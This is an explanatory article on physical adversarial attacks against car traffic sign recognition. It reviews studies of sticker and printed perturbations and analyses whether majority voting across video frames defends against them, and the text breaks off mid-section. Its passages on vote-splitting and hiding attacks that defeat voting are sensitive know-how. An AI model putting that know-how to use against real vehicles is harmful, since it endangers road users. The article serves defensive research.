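# Physical attacks on traffic sign recognition: the need to work across distances and angles, and majority voting as a defence

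## How does a car read a traffic sign, and how can the sign be attacked?

Traffic sign recognition, now common in cars, finds road signs in camera images and identifies each one. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least 13 use a windshield camera for this purpose. Driver-assistance features such as speed-limit warnings use the result, and a more automated car may also act on it without the driver.

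Nearly all current systems rely on neural networks, models that learn the task from labelled example images. A small, deliberate change to the input can make these models produce a wrong output, a known weakness that Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) survey in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*. A change designed to cause such an error is called a perturbation, and on the road an attacker can make one by putting a sticker on the sign or projecting light onto it.

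Attacking a sign is difficult because the car films it for several seconds while the distance and angle change. If the car uses majority voting over frames, it accepts a label only when more than half of its readings agree, so the perturbation has to cause the same wrong reading in most of the images. How difficult this is depends on how the system processes a sign and what the images look like as the car approaches.

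### From the camera to the dashboard

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a research system that follows the usual steps. It ran on a small, low-cost computer in a moving car for 55 minutes. A dashboard camera records 30 frames a second, and every third frame goes to a detector, a model that searches the whole image for signs and draws a box around each. The system discards boxes below a minimum size because the image of a very distant sign is too poor to read. It widens each remaining box a little, cuts out that part of the image (the crop), scales it to a fixed size and passes it to a classifier. The classifier assigns the crop one of 41 sign types and a confidence between 0 and 1.

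A detector determines whether an image contains a sign and where it is, so it can miss a real sign or report one that does not exist. A classifier receives an image already cropped to the sign and always returns one of its labels, so its typical error is returning the wrong label.

Many detectors also name the sign and need no separate classifier, whereas the detector of Mishra and colleagues only separates signs from everything else. Wang and colleagues distinguish one-stage detectors such as YOLO, known for their speed, from two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, known for their accuracy. *DARTS* (2018), a paper on attacks with altered signs, uses an older arrangement in which a simple geometric method looks for circles in the image, a neural network labels each crop, and the system discards any crop whose best label falls below a confidence threshold. A perturbation can make a sign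 disappear from such a system just by lowering the confidence below that threshold.

Next, a tracker links the boxes that show the same physical sign in successive frames. It predicts where each box will move, matches the prediction to the new detections and gives all boxes of one sign the same ID. *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2014) uses tracking so that the car responds once to each sign rather than to every image of it, and because false detections usually vanish too quickly to form a track. The system announced a sign only after three consecutive detections. On test drives past 77 stop signs, it made 682 detections, about nine per sign. It tracked 76 of the signs and produced two false tracks.

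To vote on a sign, the car has to know which readings belong to it. If the car loses track of the sign, its readings may be split between two separate counts. Tracking is difficult because standard trackers assume that an object moves across the image at a steady speed, whereas a roadside sign moves slowly at first, then speeds up towards the edge of the image and grows larger. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested trackers on a set of difficult recordings. Two standard trackers lowered the share of signs found from 73% to 68% and 69%, while a tracker that also modelled acceleration, and changes in acceleration, raised it to 74%.

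Once the readings are linked, the system can combine them. Mishra and colleagues take the most frequent of each sign's last five labels and keep it once it is stable enough. This is useful even without an attacker, because motion blur, glare, rain and passing vehicles make the label of an ordinary sign change from frame to frame. Three published recognition models that they tested scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on a standard detection measure when run on complete night-time videos than on still images selected from those videos.

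The result then goes to a dashboard display, a warning function or the software that plans the car's movements. Lazar and colleagues' system first filters the result by marking signs that are hidden, unreadable or turned away from the car. It detects signs up to 200 metres away but treats only those within 100 metres as relevant to planning. A car travelling at 108 km/h has about 3.3 seconds to react to a sign 100 metres away.

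Pavlitska and colleagues point out that sign recognition can use only camera images, so other sensors cannot correct an error. Lazar and colleagues are a partial exception because they add LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance and picks up the strong reflection from a sign's coating. LiDAR helps detect a sign and determine which way it faces, but the system still needs the camera image to identify the symbol.

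### Kinds of attack

In a physical attack, as Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, the attacker designs a perturbation on a computer and then produces it as a real object or pattern of light. A camera has to photograph it before it reaches the model. Some of the design is lost in this process, because printers do not reproduce every colour exactly and cameras do not resolve very fine detail. A perturbation on a road sign has to be strong enough for a camera to pick up, whereas attacks on digital images can use changes too faint for a person to notice.

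A targeted attack is meant to produce one chosen wrong label, such as "speed limit 45" on a stop sign. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. Systems that have to find the sign themselves are also open to hiding attacks, which make them miss a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make them report a sign that is not there. Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks when they tested commercial cars, because such attacks disable sign recognition most directly.

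Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model, including its structure and learned parameters, and can calculate how each change to the image affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker cannot see inside the model. They may be able to submit images and observe the answers, or they may have to design the perturbation against a different, publicly available model and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this last case a transfer attack. It is the realistic case for production cars, whose manufacturers do not publish their models, and the one that Wang and colleagues tested. Much of the laboratory work assumes white-box access, so its success rates apply to attackers who have the model.

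### The datasets and the research classifiers

GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is one of two collections of sign images used throughout this field, and dates from a 2011 competition. According to its official page, *GTSRB dataset*, it has more than 50,000 images in more than 40 classes, each showing a single sign between 15×15 and 250×250 pixels. The training images are grouped into tracks, each with 30 images of one physical sign. According to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023), the makers fixed the number per track to avoid having many nearly identical images. The same paper notes that the test images, unlike the training images, are not kept in time order. Accuracy on the standard test set is therefore measured on separate images, and cannot show how well voting across the images from a car's approach to a sign would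 work.

The American counterpart is LISA, named after the Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles at the University of California, San Diego. The laboratory's page, *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, lists 47 US sign types and 7,855 annotated signs on 6,610 video frames, with the smallest signs measuring 6×6 pixels.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained one classifier on each collection for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the paper that introduced the sticker attack RP2. LISA-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and a final layer that picks the label. It covers only the 17 most common LISA signs, since the others had too few examples, and labels 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN is somewhat more elaborate and labels 95.7% correctly. The team had no German stop signs for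 its physical experiments, so it replaced those in the dataset with American ones. Pavlitska and colleagues report that both models became standard for later attack studies. This makes results comparable across papers, but it also means that much of the evidence comes from small networks that receive images already cropped to the sign.

The usual measure of an attack is the per-frame success rate, the share of tested images in which it has its intended effect. Eykholt and colleagues define it with a safeguard. For every image of the attacked sign they take one of the clean sign from the same distance and angle, and they count only positions from which the model reads the clean sign correctly:

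success rate = (positions where the clean sign is read correctly and the attacked sign gets the target label) ÷ (positions where the clean sign is read correctly)

This keeps the model's ordinary mistakes from counting as successes. For an untargeted attack, the formula counts any wrong label, not just the target. Whether an attack is scored as targeted or untargeted can change its success rate considerably. In one test, a right-turn sign with a printed perturbation was photographed at 15 combinations of distance and angle. LISA-CNN classified it as a stop sign, the target, in 11 photographs and as some other wrong sign in the remaining four. The targeted success rate was therefore 73%, and the untargeted rate was 100%.

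### What the camera sees during an approach

In an idealised camera, a sign's width in pixels equals the focal length (in pixels) times the sign's real width, divided by its distance, so its image grows as the car approaches. Eykholt and colleagues used a 76 cm stop sign. Their drive-by tests began about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, which a smartphone filmed from a car moving along a straight track at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame.

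The table applies these figures to a car at a constant 20 mph (about 9 metres a second). Three inputs are assumptions: a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 3 metres to the side of the camera's path and facing straight down the road, and a camera rate of 30 frames a second. The viewing angle is the angle between the camera's line of sight to the sign and the direction the sign faces.

| Distance along the road | Width in the image | Viewing angle | Time left | Readings left (every tenth frame) |
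|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 m | 10 pixels | 2° | 8.5 s | 25 |
| 51 m | 15 pixels | 3° | 5.7 s | 17 |
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 6° | 3.4 s | 10 |
| 10 m | 76 pixels | 17° | 1.1 s | 3 |
| 5 m | 152 pixels | 31° | 0.6 s | 1 |

The whole approach gives about 256 frames, and so about 25 readings. At 60 mph, the same stretch takes under three seconds and gives about 85 frames, or eight readings. A car that brakes for the sign collects extra readings at close range.

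The focal length is the least certain assumption, and real cameras often magnify more. *Traffic signs dataset*, a page on recordings from Swedish roads, gives a width of about 50 pixels for a 90 cm sign at 30 metres, which corresponds to a focal length of nearly 1,700 pixels. Lazar and colleagues mention signs of 10×10 pixels at 200 metres, which would require a focal length of about 2,600 pixels for a 76 cm sign. With a longer focal length, the sign reaches each width in the table at a greater distance. At 1,700 pixels, the stop sign is already 10 pixels wide at about 130 metres. The viewing angles at each distance stay the same.

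The sign gains only 15 pixels in width over the first 46 metres, but 76 between 10 and 5 metres. The angle hardly changes until about the last 10 metres, although Eykholt and colleagues note that turns, lane changes and curves also alter it. Because the readings are evenly spaced, about 3 metres apart, the sign is less than 25 pixels wide in about 15 of the 25, and is both large and at a steep angle in only about three.

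Which of these readings count depends on the minimum size, in the image, of a sign the system accepts. Møgelmose and colleagues set theirs at 15×15 pixels because image features became unreliable below that. With the camera assumed here, this limit excludes readings from beyond 51 metres and leaves about 17, ten of them from the last 30 metres.

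## Why must an attack work at many distances and angles?

In the example approach at 20 mph, a perturbation that works only between 20 and 10 metres from the sign spoils three or four of about 25 readings, while a majority requires 13. The argument that such an attack fails has three premises:

1. As the car approaches, its distance and angle to the sign change, and so does the image of the sign.
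2. The car reads the sign in several of these images and combines the readings, for instance by majority vote.
3. A perturbation causes the wrong reading only within a narrow band of distances and angles.

The correct readings therefore outvote the wrong ones, and the car recognises the sign. Geometry determines how the car's view of the sign changes, and the manufacturer decides whether the car uses majority voting. But the narrow band of distances and angles at which the attack works depends on how the attacker designs the perturbation, and two papers from 2017 treated it in opposite ways.

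Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, treated the narrow band as a property of existing attacks. They concluded that an attacked stop sign would not be dangerous, because a simple rolling majority vote over the frames would still identify it correctly. They also expected attacks to be weaker far away, so that the vote would start with many correct readings. Those early readings help only if the car acts on them before they drop out of the voting window.

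Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, an earlier version of the RP2 paper, treated the narrow band as a problem for the attacker to solve. They wrote that a successful perturbation has to produce the target label over a range of distances, angles and image resolutions. One reason, given in the final version of the paper, is that a vehicle will probably take a majority vote over its readings, so an attack has to succeed in most of them.

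### The experiments of Lu and colleagues

Lu and colleagues started from 180 photographs of stop signs, which they took with a phone from the passenger window of a car. They designed perturbations against two models. The first was the detector YOLO, already trained on a general collection of photographs that includes stop signs. The second was VGG16, a standard image classifier, which they trained on German signs from GTSRB. This classifier could not recognise American stop signs, so they added 150 of their own images of those signs to the training set.

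They used three methods, all of which need white-box access and start from a single image:

- The fast sign method changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. (The "sign" is the plus or minus of the change and has nothing to do with traffic signs.)
- The iterative method takes many smaller steps of this kind, here 20, and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit.
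- The L-BFGS method, named after an optimisation algorithm, searches for a perturbation that is as small as possible but still produces the wrong output.

The fast sign method changed pixels by 51 on a scale from 0 to 255, much more than was usual. Lu and colleagues chose large perturbations to show that even strong attacks would fail, and they mention that smaller ones did worse in the physical world. Against YOLO, all three methods were used as hiding attacks, which pushed every number in the detector's output towards zero so that it would report nothing.

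The team then cropped the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They used 100 signs for the attacks on YOLO and 30 for those on VGG16, and printed each in one clean and three perturbed versions, for a total of 520 prints.

To score the photographs, they used the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that stop being adversarial once someone has printed and photographed them. The measure comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*:

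destruction rate = (images read correctly when clean, misread when perturbed, and read correctly again in the photograph) ÷ (images read correctly when clean and misread when perturbed)

A rate of 0% means that every attack survived being printed and photographed, and a rate of 100% means that none did. Kurakin and colleagues had found that a large share of their perturbed images still fooled a classifier when photographed with a phone. However, they pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, and their software used markers on the page to straighten each picture and restore its original size. Their test therefore included the losses from printer and camera but hardly any change of viewpoint, which Lu and colleagues set out to add.

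| Perturbation designed against | Method | Stop sign detected at 0.5 m | Stop sign detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO (100 signs) | None (clean print) | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| | Fast sign | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| VGG16 (30 signs) | None (clean print) | 67% | 30% | – | – |
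| | Fast sign | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on YOLO fits the argument best. It still worked on about two thirds of the signs at half a metre, but on only one in seven at 1.5 metres. The fast sign attack designed against VGG16 was much more effective from further away, with its destruction rate (the share of attacks that stopped working) falling from 70% to 22%. Lu and colleagues concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance and loses effect on either side of it. This claim is better supported than the simpler one that attacks fade with distance, and it means that the first readings in a vote are not guaranteed to be correct.

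For a road test, the team printed stop signs and their perturbed versions on posters, cut them out and attached them one at a time to a real stop sign. A car with a webcam on its windshield drove towards the sign several times while YOLO processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely misread the perturbed signs. In one run, it labelled a perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in all the others. The team attributed the two misreadings to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors.

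They tested the effect of angle only in the laboratory, with one clean and one perturbed sign on a poster. YOLO recognised both signs from 20 centimetres to 2 metres, except that at one angle, from about 20 centimetres, it consistently labelled the perturbed sign a toilet. It still recognised the clean sign at that angle.

### Why a perturbation has a best distance

Each pixel of a camera image records the average light from a small patch of the sign, and the patch grows with distance. For the example camera, a pixel covers 1 centimetre of the sign at 10 metres and 5 centimetres at 50 metres. Light and dark stripes need at least two pixels per repeat to show up. Stripes that repeat every 2 centimetres therefore blur into an even grey beyond 10 metres, while stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres stay visible to about 50 metres.

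Lu and colleagues explain their results in the same way. The perturbations they computed against YOLO had fine patterns, which a camera can capture only from close up. Those they computed against VGG16 were coarser and easier to see from a distance.

Blurring explains why a fine pattern fails far away, but not why a coarse one should work less well close up. The cause is probably the sign's size in the network's input. A detector such as YOLO scales the whole camera image to a fixed size, so a sign three times closer still appears about three times wider. The network's first layers respond to patterns of a certain size in pixels, so a blotch that is the right size at 1.5 metres may be too large at half a metre. The printed word "STOP" is also sharper at the closer distance.

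This effect matters less for a classifier, because the sign fills its crop at any distance and distance mainly changes the sharpness. LISA-CNN's crops are 32×32 pixels. With the example camera, the stop sign is less than 32 pixels wide beyond about 24 metres, and enlarging the crop does not restore the lost detail.

The viewing angle also distorts a pattern, because a flat sign looks narrower from the side. At 5 metres in the example approach, the angle is 31° and the sign appears at 86% of its full width. At 60°, it would appear at half its full width.

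Some perturbations fail before the image loses any visible detail. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) describes a cat picture altered so that a classifier took it for a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 undid the effect. A sign 50 metres away grows by that much in a car's camera when the car drives 10 centimetres towards it, which takes about a hundredth of a second at 20 mph. Such a small change removes practically no detail, so the attack must have depended on exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues had already said that uncontrolled photography could destroy this kind of dependence.

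### Weak points of the study

The most serious problem with the A4 tests is that YOLO often missed signs nobody had altered. In the tests of attacks on YOLO, it detected only 65% of the clean prints at half a metre and 28% at 1.5 metres. The low rate at 1.5 metres left little room for an attack to reduce detection further, and YOLO detected 27% of the signs altered by the iterative attack. The attack made almost no difference at that distance, but a car with this detector would have missed most of the signs even without it.

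Voting needs correct readings in most frames, so readings that are merely no worse than usual are not enough. According to the paper's abstract, the network classifies most pictures of a perturbed image correctly. But in the A4 tests, YOLO detected the stop sign in more than half of the photographs for only two of the 12 combinations of attack and distance. These photographs showed many different prints, not successive frames of one sign, so they do not show whether a vote would have succeeded or failed. Lu and colleagues proposed the rolling vote but did not report running one.

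The low detection rates also make the samples smaller. The published destruction rates match whole numbers of signs if the team divided by the number of clean prints YOLO detected at the same distance. In that case, the iterative attack's rate rose from 32% (21 of 65 signs) to 86% (24 of 28), and the fast sign attack's rate fell from 70% (14 of 20) to 22% (2 of 9). The rise is large enough to take seriously, but the fall is only suggestive because a few signs more or less would change it considerably.

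Besides the change in distance, the photographs added a background around each print, whereas the team had computed each perturbation for a tightly cropped image that the sign filled. YOLO detected 11% of the clean crops as digital images but 65% of the same crops when printed and photographed from half a metre. The background may also have made some perturbed signs detectable again, whatever the distance. The comparison between 0.5 and 1.5 metres is less affected, since both sets of photographs had a background.

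Those two distances, 0.5 and 1.5 metres, cover very little of a real approach. From there, a print that fills the 21 cm width of an A4 page looks as large as a 76 cm stop sign does from about 1.8 and 5.4 metres. A car at 20 mph travels from 5.4 to 1.8 metres away in less than half a second, enough time for one or two of the 25 readings.

Lu and colleagues included VGG16 to check whether distance also defeats attacks on a classifier. But according to the caption of their results table, they used YOLO for all evaluations. The lower half of the table therefore shows how well perturbations designed against VGG16 transferred to YOLO. It cannot show whether VGG16 itself would have misclassified the photographs, so the paper has no direct evidence about classifiers.

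That leaves the road test as the best evidence for the argument, because it covers a real approach with a moving camera. But Lu and colleagues describe it in the least detail, giving no speed and no number of runs or frames. At 20 mph, two frames a second would mean one reading every 4.5 metres. YOLO also detected the posters, clean or perturbed, only at shorter distances than a real stop sign, which the team attributed to the posters' smaller size, blurrier image and weaker reflection. As far as the paper specifies, the posters carried the finely patterned perturbations designed against YOLO. A coarse pattern like the one that left 7% of signs detectable at 1.5 metres would have been a harder test.

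Lu and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They call their angle experiment simple and describe the effect of angle as a hypothesis that needs a fuller test. They also concede that their attack on YOLO may have produced weak perturbations, because it tried to change every number in the output, including the box coordinates, when only the confidence in "stop sign" mattered.

### From a reassurance to a requirement

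Each of the three methods computed a perturbation for one image at one size and angle, and did not optimise it for any other. The failure of such perturbations from a moving car is good evidence about the standard attacks of mid-2017, but little evidence about what an attacker could achieve by designing for the car's whole approach to the sign. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct examples that are adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

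On 17 July 2017, OpenAI published images that fooled a classifier at many scales and perspectives, and presented them as a challenge to "a claim from last week" that self-driving cars would be hard to trick. The accompanying paper, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017), reports a way to make adversarial examples robust to a range of transformations. A later version of the paper cites Lu and colleagues for the finding that examples made with standard techniques fail when the viewpoint varies. The two groups therefore agreed that existing attacks had this weakness, but disagreed about whether better ones were possible.

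Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues extended the answer to road signs with RP2, which optimises a perturbation over photographs from many positions. An earlier version of their paper says Lu and colleagues tested imperceptible perturbations on A4 paper, which is not quite fair, since the perturbations were large and some were put on a real stop sign in front of a moving car. The final version more usefully points out that Lu and colleagues tested detectors, whereas RP2 attacks classifiers. RP2 differs from the earlier attacks both in how it designs the perturbation and in the kind of model it has to fool, so comparing the two papers cannot separate the effects of these differences. Later in 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four researchers who had offered the original reassurance, reported physical objects that fool detectors too in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

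Researchers have since made this requirement part of how they define a physical attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, uses the term "physically realizable" only for examples that remain adversarial when viewed from various viewpoints in the three-dimensional world. A weaker form of the original argument still holds. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a paper on detecting attacks against self-driving cars, found that tracking objects across frames makes an attack harder, but that carefully made perturbations still deceive the detector.

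The number of views an attack has to cover depends on when the car makes its decision. Evtimov and colleagues tested stationary signs from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). They tested viewing angles of up to 60° only at 5 feet, and photographed the sign straight on from 25 feet outwards. They did not count an attack as a failure if the classifier recognised the stop sign at less than 5 feet, because the car could no longer stop in time. By the same reasoning, an attack does not have to work while the sign is still too small for the system to accept, so it has to win the vote only at the distances in between.

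## How does voting over frames work, and when does it stop an attack?

Lu and colleagues proposed a rolling majority vote but gave no details of how it should work. The procedure is short, and *Evaluating Computer Vision Techniques for Urban Mobility on Large-Scale, Unconstrained Roads* (2021), which applies it to traffic signs among other things, describes it as a standard technique. It has four steps:

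1. Link the readings. The system keeps a separate list of labels for each sign that the tracker follows.
2. Classify every j-th frame, because classifying all of them takes too much computing power.
3. Keep the last n labels. Once the list is full, each new label pushes out the oldest.
4. Count the labels and output the winner. The system repeats the count after each new reading, so the output can change during the approach.

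Eykholt and colleagues used j = 10 in their drive-by tests. They also tried j = 15 and saw no significant change in the attack's success rate. This is unsurprising because skipping frames reduces the number of votes but not, on average, the share that are wrong.

Two systems combine readings across frames, though neither faced an attack. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes a model car whose labels flickered from frame to frame because its builders had few training images, so they added a strict majority vote over the last five frames. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps every reading of the current sign and clears the list when the next sign appears. Combining the readings made the classifier more accurate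 on the image tracks in GTSRB's training set, with simulated rain, dirt and blur.

### Ways of counting the votes

One formula covers the common variants:

score of a label = sum of (weight × confidence) over the readings that gave this label

The simplest count sets every weight and confidence to 1, so a label's score is the number of times it was read. Plurality voting outputs the label with the highest score. Majority voting outputs that label only if it has more than half of the votes, and otherwise outputs nothing.

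Papers often use "majority voting" both for choosing the label with the most votes and for requiring a label to get more than half. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), where several models vote on one image, describes the first rule in its text but gives the second in its formula. Mishra and colleagues use the first rule, taking the most frequent of the last five labels. The two rules give the same result when only two labels receive votes and the number of readings is odd, but an attack can produce three or more labels.

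A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidence scores for each label, so a few confident readings can beat a larger number of doubtful ones. Two readings at 0.9 total 1.8, while three at 0.5 total only 1.5. *Saliency Driven Object recognition in egocentric videos with deep CNN* (2016) uses this method and gives as its reason that wrong labels often have much lower scores than correct ones. This may be true of ordinary errors, but an attacker can design a perturbation to produce high confidence in the wrong label. When Eykholt and colleagues tested stickers on GTSRB-CNN, the target label had a confidence of at least 0.86 in 10 of the 12 photographs where the attack succeeded, so weighting by confidence would have strengthened most of those wrong votes.

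Another option is to give more weight to readings from nearby. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) suggests this in a footnote. The Auriga car uses an extreme version. A depth camera measures the distance to each sign, and the software rejects any sign more than 0.85 metres away, equivalent to 8.5 metres for a full-size car. Close images show the sign in more detail, so the readings are usually better. But the attack then has to work at fewer distances, and the attacker can ignore the long part of the approach where a fine pattern would blur.

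Mishra and colleagues add a lock to their vote. Once a label has at least three of the last five readings and a high enough average confidence, the system keeps it. A different label can replace it only by also reaching three of five and beating its average confidence by a set margin. On ordinary signs, voting alone raised accuracy from 64.75% to 65.17%, and adding the lock raised it to 75.33%. Under attack, the lock would make the first label to qualify harder to replace, whether or not it was correct. Spatial memorisation, in which a car remembers a recognised sign as it drives on, also gives early readings a lasting effect.

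### The chance of winning a majority

Suppose that each reading shows the attacker's target label with probability p and the correct label otherwise, and that the readings are independent, so that one result tells nothing about the next. For an odd number of readings n, the attack wins if it gets at least m = (n + 1)/2 of them. The chance of exactly k successes is the number of ways to choose k readings out of n, written C(n, k), times the probability of each such pattern. Adding up all the winning totals gives:

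P(attack wins) = sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

With 25 readings, as in the example approach, the sum runs from 13 to 25.

| Chance that the attack succeeds in one reading (p) | Wins a vote of 5 | Wins a vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
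| 0.8 | 0.94 | more than 0.999 |

Voting protects the car when an attack works in fewer than half of frames and helps the attacker when it works in more than half. An attack that works in 60% of frames fools a car that relies on one random frame 60% of the time, but it fools a car that votes over 25 frames 85% of the time. Voting over more frames strengthens both effects. With 101 frames, an attack that works in 40% of them fools the car only about 2% of the time.

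This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it covers a majority vote between two options, with assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. If each voter is right with a probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. If that probability is below one half, a larger jury does worse.

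To see why, suppose two readings are added to an odd number of them. They can change the result only if the attack was one vote behind and both go its way, or one vote ahead and both go against it. Being one vote ahead is p/(1 − p) times as likely as being one behind, because it takes one more success and one fewer failure. If the chance of being one behind is b, the new readings add bp² to the attack's chance of winning the vote and subtract b × p/(1 − p) × (1 − p)², which is bp(1 − p). The amount added is larger exactly when p is above one half.

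*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority is the best possible rule for combining independent, equally accurate readings if each is right more than half the time and both labels are equally likely beforehand. Weighting the readings can improve on this only if some are more reliable than others and the weights reflect the difference. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that weights can make a majority reliable if they correlate with the voters' competence. When the weights are based on confidence, a perturbation that produces confident errors weakens that correlation.

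### The wrong readings have to agree

The calculation assumed a single wrong label. In practice, a perturbation may produce one label from far away and another from close up. Suppose the 25 readings of an attacked stop sign are:

- Stop: 10
- Speed Limit 45: 9
- Yield: 6

The classifier is wrong in 15 of 25 readings, or 60%, but a plurality vote still returns Stop because the errors are split between two labels. A strict majority vote returns nothing, since no label has 13 votes. In the formula, p is the rate for a single wrong label, so for Speed Limit 45 it is 0.36, not the untargeted success rate of 0.6.

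Splitting the wrong readings between two labels does not always help the car. If Speed Limit 45 had 10 readings, Stop nine and Yield six, Speed Limit 45 would win a plurality vote with 40% of the readings. The Yield readings would have taken votes away from Stop without adding any to the target. A strict majority vote would still return no label, because none would have more than half the readings.

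Whether an empty result is safe depends on what the car does next. If it slows down or alerts the driver, the vote has prevented the worst outcome. But if it treats an undecided sign as no sign at all, it drives past the stop sign, just as it would after a successful hiding attack. An attacker who only wants the car to miss the sign can then succeed by splitting the vote.

### When the reading is missing

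When a hiding attack works on a frame, the detector finds no sign, so the classifier produces no wrong label for other frames to outvote. The result then depends on how the system treats frames with no detection.

One way to handle frames with no detection is to leave them out of the vote. *Bicycle Detection Based On Multi-feature and Multi-frame Fusion in low-resolution traffic videos* (2017) describes a system that does this. If a car did the same, an attack that hid a stop sign in 20 of 25 frames would leave five readings, all for Stop, and the car would still recognise the sign. The attack would have to work in practically every frame. But a handful of readings is weak evidence, and the bicycle paper describes its rule as reliable only from about ten detections. Leaving out frames also makes it easier to change the label. If an attack hides the sign in 10 frames and produces Speed Limit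 45 in eight of the other 15, the wrong label wins the majority after appearing in only 32% of the frames.

The alternative is to require at least m detections in n frames. A hiding attack then has to leave fewer than m detections. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters for an attack that hides the sign in 80% of frames, again assuming independent frames.

| The system reports a sign after | Chance that the attack hides it |
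|---|---|
| at least 3 detections in 25 frames | 0.10 |
| 3 consecutive detections within 25 frames | 0.86 |
| at least 13 detections in 25 frames | more than 0.999 |

The system that Møgelmose and colleagues tested on stop signs used the second kind of rule. No value of m is best against both hiding and appearing attacks, because a lower threshold is safer against the first but more vulnerable to the second. If an attacker can make the detector report a non-existent sign in 20% of frames, the first rule accepts the sign 90% of the time, the second 14% and the third almost never.

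Trackers can add to the effect of a hiding attack. When Mishra and colleagues attached their tracking and voting steps to another detector, the tracker dropped 7.4% of the detector's detections, mostly low-confidence ones on tracks it had not yet confirmed. Such a filter could also drop detections that a perturbation has weakened but not removed.

An attack that hides a sign in most frames may still fail if the detector finds the sign in time for the car to brake. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed stop signs carrying published hiding attacks from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance band and fed these rates into a driving simulator with a tracker. The attack with the highest average success rate hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 71.2% of frames, yet the simulated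 car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

The 71.2% figure overstates how well the attack worked. It is the unweighted average of the miss rates in nine distance bands, and in the five farthest, beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 did not detect the clean sign either. Between 5 and 10 metres, it found the attacked sign in 90% of frames. Eykholt and colleagues' formula would have left out the distant bands, because it counts only positions where the model reads the clean sign correctly. The result is therefore good evidence that an average rate can mislead, but weak evidence that tracking defeats an attack that hides a sign most of the time.

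### Successive frames show nearly the same view

So far, we have treated each reading as an independent trial. In a real approach, consecutive readings are similar. In the example, the stop sign grows only from 15 to 16 pixels wide between one reading at 50 metres and the next at 47. A perturbation that works at one of these distances will probably work at the other, so errors cluster in consecutive readings. Rain and dirt on the sign or lens also cause errors, and in the simulations by Groß and colleagues these conditions stay the same for the whole approach.

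Groß and colleagues warn against treating such readings as independent. Suppose five readings each have a 10% chance of being wrong. Multiplying these chances gives a one in 100,000 chance that all five are wrong, but if the same patch of dirt causes every error, the true chance is close to one in ten.

The same problem affects the jury theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call its independence assumption "notoriously violated" and say it leads to the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes an extreme case in which all voters always vote the same way, so the majority is right with the same probability p as a single voter, however many voters there are. Likewise, voting over 25 copies of one frame is no more accurate than classifying that frame once.

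For cases in between, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper on groups of language models that vote on answers, uses an approximation that replaces the correlated votes with a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of readings = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

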